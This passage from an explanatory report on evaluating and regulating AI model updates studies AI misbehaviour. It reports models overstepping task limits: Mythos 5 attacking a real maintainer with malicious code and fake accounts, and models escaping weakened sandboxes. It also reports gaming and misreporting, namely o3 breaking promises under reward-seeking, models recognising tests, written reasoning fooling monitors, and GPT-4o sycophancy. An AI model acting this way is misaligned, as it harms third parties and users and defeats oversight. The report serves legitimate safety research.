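- The bank may extrapolate too far. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase, while popular models answer billions of prompts.
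- An update can change C and k. Jones and colleagues made each forecast for a single model, so the bank would have to measure the probabilities again for every version.

The method also works only if the sample contains some trace of the behaviour, and a hidden trigger may leave none. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no practical amount of testing inputs and outputs will find.

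### When a model recognises a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well models could attack computer networks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. No harm resulted, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in 9 of 43 runs.

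In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI. They had models continue from a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack. Another program simulated the internet, so nothing the models did could affect anyone. The researchers also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

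With 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, though, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said attacking would cause harm, so asking a model what is acceptable cannot replace testing what it does.

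The only exception was Opus 5.5, one of the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Company | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
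| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring because when it held back, it usually gave a practical obstacle as its main reason, and a more capable successor may overcome that obstacle. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all did well in these scenarios but often attacked in the replay, which started with the attack already under way.

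Anthropic's newer models may have improved because they are better aligned, meaning that they more reliably act as intended. But they also recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an *alignment evaluation*, which tests for this. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The problem has since grown, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

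### Separating the two explanations

The simplest check is to look only at the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. Suppose the bank's assistant mentions a test in 96 of 100 runs and never misbehaves. A hundred clean runs would normally put the failure rate below about 3 percent. But only four runs show how the assistant behaves when it doesn't mention a test, and four clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent.

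Those four runs may also be unusual. Perhaps they offered less temptation, or perhaps the assistant recognised the test without writing that down.

Testers could get better evidence from an experiment that keeps the task the same but varies how strongly each version recognises it as a test. If the new version still behaves better than the old one when neither recognises the test, recognition can't explain the whole improvement. If the advantage disappears, recognition probably explains most of it.

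A model's suspicions can also make it behave worse in a test than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody was at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated, but the target was real.

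### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Developers who use reinforcement learning hope that a model rewarded for high scores learns to do what they intended. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, and no test that uses such a grader can tell them apart.

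Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Their method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
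3. Give both copies the same tasks. The more their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents have to describe preferences of the grader that conflict with someone else's, because models in early trials that learned only one authority's preferences tended to attribute them to the others too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

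To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the correct authority in most tests, although the model trained to please users still sometimes appeared to favour the grader.

They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version on preferences about harmless points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, though the trend was strong on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become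 more responsive to authority in general.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
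| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of the grader. The second column shows the model becoming less honest with further training, but testers who saw only the first column would have concluded the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

These were unfinished versions without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the results suggest another reason training on cases like a failed test may not carry over to other situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders check for honesty in those cases.

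### What testers can add to a suite

**More realistic tests** give the model less reason to suspect it is being tested, so a pass is better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. AISI has compared eight models on the same simulated scenarios, which seem to become less convincing as models improve. GPT-5.5 stated in less than 10 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 89 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the replay for this reason. A test on real systems would be more convincing, but Mythos 5 reached a real maintainer in such a test. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

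Measurements inside the model can reveal suspicions that it doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also altered the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the representation affects behaviour.

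Anthropic has also compared several versions this way, looking for internal evidence that a model treated an audit as a test and let this affect a choice. It found such evidence in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The bank could make such measurements only with access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through an online service seldom provide.

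Monitoring after release covers the questions customers actually ask, which are more numerous than any suite could include. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using it to forecast how long a model can stay in use at low risk. They haven't tested this on a released model. A monitor can also block an action, such as a suspicious transfer, before it takes effect.

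Monitors can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

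A model's explanations can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In its pre-release tests, AISI has tracked how easy successive models are to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

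## How developers and regulators test updated models

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year. For each update, the company had to decide which tests to repeat, which version to compare the results with, and what should stop the release. The bank faces the same decisions with far fewer staff. The largest developers have published how they make some of these decisions, and governments have begun to regulate those developers.

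### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process as of May 2025. Developers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. That model went through four kinds of checks:

1. Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
2. Expert testers talked to it at length and judged whether it behaved as intended.
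3. Safety tests checked how it responded to dangerous requests and to questions about subjects such as suicide. The tests that could block a release were mostly about users who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress.
4. A small number of users tried the new version in an *A/B test*, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

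Anthropic reports its test results in *system cards*, long documents that accompany its major models. It often compares a new model with the previous one in the same family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. When Anthropic added a suite of longer conversations about elections, it reported results for both Opus 4.8 and the new Opus 5 so that the two could still be compared.

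An upgrade can improve some behaviours and worsen others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic knew about these regressions when it released the model.

Small gains in dangerous abilities can add up over many releases, just as small losses of safety can. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which teams did biological research with Anthropic's models. Graders estimated that the work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the new model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what number would have reached it.

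Employees often use a model before the public does, so some checks have to happen before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a 24-hour period of alignment testing that the company introduced for Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use the first version in tools such as Claude Code. The report also argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones. That experience is reasonable evidence if the new models resemble the old ones, but the report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

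Test results can stop a release only if someone has the authority to act on them. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release over safety concerns. Government directives also led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restore the previous version when something goes wrong, if it kept a copy. It can't take back the answers the model has already given, and if it has published the weights, it can't recall other people's copies.

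### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of users and more recent data. One added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

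Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, and two changes each add 2 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, by 8 to 7, but the flattering answer scores higher with both, by 9 to 8, so training begins to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem, just as proving two patches correct separately does not prove that the merged program is correct.

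When OpenAI tested the combined model, the automated results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test measured their reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test, so the test couldn't provide an independent check.

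Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not asked the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy either. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

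OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a few people's vague doubts. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem lasted only a few days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

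OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
- Some updates would go first to users who volunteered to try them and give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

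The first change helps with the next sycophantic update, but the second could matter more because it also covers problems nobody has written a test for.

The closest case from 2026 is probably Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the model and found that it would attack a real software project. However, Anthropic says the institute had disabled the cyber safeguards that protect models on general release, such as Fable 5. Ordinary users ran into the problem with GPT-4o in everyday conversations. A company can fix that kind of failure by restoring an older version, but a failure that appears only in unusual conditions may go unnoticed for much longer.

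### Comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with earlier versions

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model was less likely than earlier ones to escape from a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

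Testers need far more scenarios to detect a small difference than a large one. According to the formula for comparing two versions, they need only about 16 scenarios per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 39 to 3.1 percent, though the formula is rough for such small samples. They need about 122,000 per model to detect a drop from 3.3 to 3.1 percent. Running both models on the same scenarios would reduce that number, but even in the best case they would need several thousand.

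The figures therefore support the claim that Mythos 5.2 leaves the sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 in this test. They give little reason to think it is safer than Opus 5.5. They also don't isolate the effect of the latest update, because none of the three figures is for Mythos 5.1, the version that Mythos 5.2 replaced.

Mythos 5 is also an easy baseline to beat. A model that left the sandbox in 20 percent of scenarios would do so roughly half as often as Mythos 5, but still six times as often as Opus 5.5. If Anthropic wants a fixed baseline for future versions, Opus 5.5 would be a better choice.

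Most ordinary tasks offer no such opportunity, so we can't treat 3.1 percent as the rate in ordinary use. If a company's agents met 10,000 similar opportunities and the rate carried over, they would take about 310 of them. The rate might be higher outside tests, since Mythos 5.2 often infers that it may be in a test.

Outside testers don't always see the version that customers get. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. If training continued after that snapshot, someone would have to check whether the conclusion still held for the final model.

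The safeguards around a model can change too. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication because it described the initial version of a safeguard that Anthropic had since replaced. Safeguards also differ between customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable with its safeguards on therefore doesn't show what an approved organisation could do with Mythos.

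### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out two levels of testing.

Under the code, developers run lighter tests, which may be fully automated, at points they choose in advance. These points can depend on time, training compute or a model's stage of development. Developers must do a full assessment before they first release a model, and again if something materially undermines their argument that its risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A developer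 that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Each model's report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would no longer hold. The list is a little like a function's contract because developers can use it to see which changes require them to revisit the argument, but unlike with a contract, nobody can prove the list is complete.

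Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. They can also skip it if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk. For a given risk, that requires three things:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm, compared with a reference model already accepted as safe.
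- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- There are no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions does not need independent outside testers for that risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller or weaker copy of a tested model, but it is riskier for a fine-tuned one. The second condition concerns what a model can do, while fine-tuning can change what it is willing to do, as happened when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code. The third condition covers such changes only if the developer already knows about them or has good reason to suspect them. Small changes could also add up over several updates if each accepted version becomes the reference for the next.

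The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests and request corrections. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

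Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers' results are hard to compare because they use different methods and baselines. It also finds that developers test special access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases, which is a concern for models like Mythos.

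The EU GPAI Code of Practice tries to separate the people who check risks from those who want to release a product. One way to comply is to assign an executive who does not also run research or product development to monitor risk management, though this measure doesn't give that executive a veto. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this measure because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

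### California's law and the FDA's advance plans

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is mainly about disclosure and doesn't require anyone to approve an update. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks in the report and explain in a separate public document how they decide when a modification is substantial. The developer therefore sets the threshold, but outsiders can see and criticise it.

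The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a significant change. Since a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original product. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

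1. a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
2. a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results the new version must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, both for each change and for all of them together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan could allow it to release versions retrained on images from new cameras, provided that each version still recognises at least 95 percent of cancers in a separate set of images. If the company wants the software to diagnose eczema as well, it needs a new authorisation.

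| Rule | What triggers new work | Who decides that an update qualifies | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A change that materially undermines the safety argument | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | A full assessment before release |
| SB 53 | A substantial modification | The developer, by its own published criteria | A public report by the time of release |
| FDA plan | Any change listed in the plan | The FDA, when it approves the plan | The tests in the plan, with results fixed in advance |

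Two features of the FDA's system address problems that have come up with language models. Assessing all the changes together might reveal combinations of changes that cause problems, like the one in GPT-4o. The law also limits drift between products. A company that seeks clearance for a product because it is equivalent to one with an approved change plan must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under the plan.

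The bank could write a similar plan for monthly updates to its mortgage advice. The plan would set the required scores before training and treat any change outside the plan as a new product. A plan for a general-purpose assistant would be much harder to write, because skin-cancer software has one purpose and two main kinds of error, while people ask ChatGPT for help with almost anything. A plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had included a test for sycophancy or a rule about what to do when expert testers had doubts.

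### How much to test after a small update

Full testing of every update would be slow. The EU code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. At that rate, testing five updates a year one after another would take 100 business days. Some updates fix safety problems, so a delay can leave people using a less safe version. Frequent full tests would also use up hidden prompts and occupy scarce outside experts with changes that mostly have little effect. Developers can practically run light automated tests after every training run.

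The main argument against testing small updates lightly is that developers can't reliably tell which updates are small. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. The amount of training data doesn't reliably predict an update's effect either, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Light tests also tend to repeat what developers already measure, so running them more often won't detect sycophancy if none of them test for it.

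Still, a short test for sycophancy, or a closer look at the experts' doubts, might have been enough to stop the GPT-4o update's release, so the case doesn't show that every update needs the longest possible evaluation. It would make sense to test every update lightly but broadly, whatever its supposed size, and use the results to decide how much more testing it needs.

For a light test, the bank could run its 1,000 prompts on the exact version it plans to release and have a few employees spend a day looking for anything odd. A new kind of failure, a significant drop from the fixed baseline or an unexplained concern would trigger a full assessment. The bank should also schedule full assessments at regular intervals, because light tests could miss the same problem every time.

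The bank could then release the update to 1 percent of customers before the rest. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, about ten cases will occur in the first 100,000 conversations, but the bank will find them only if someone reads the answers or an automatic check looks for that fault. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office said at a meeting with developers in July 2026 that information about how people use a model after release can complement the tests done beforehand.
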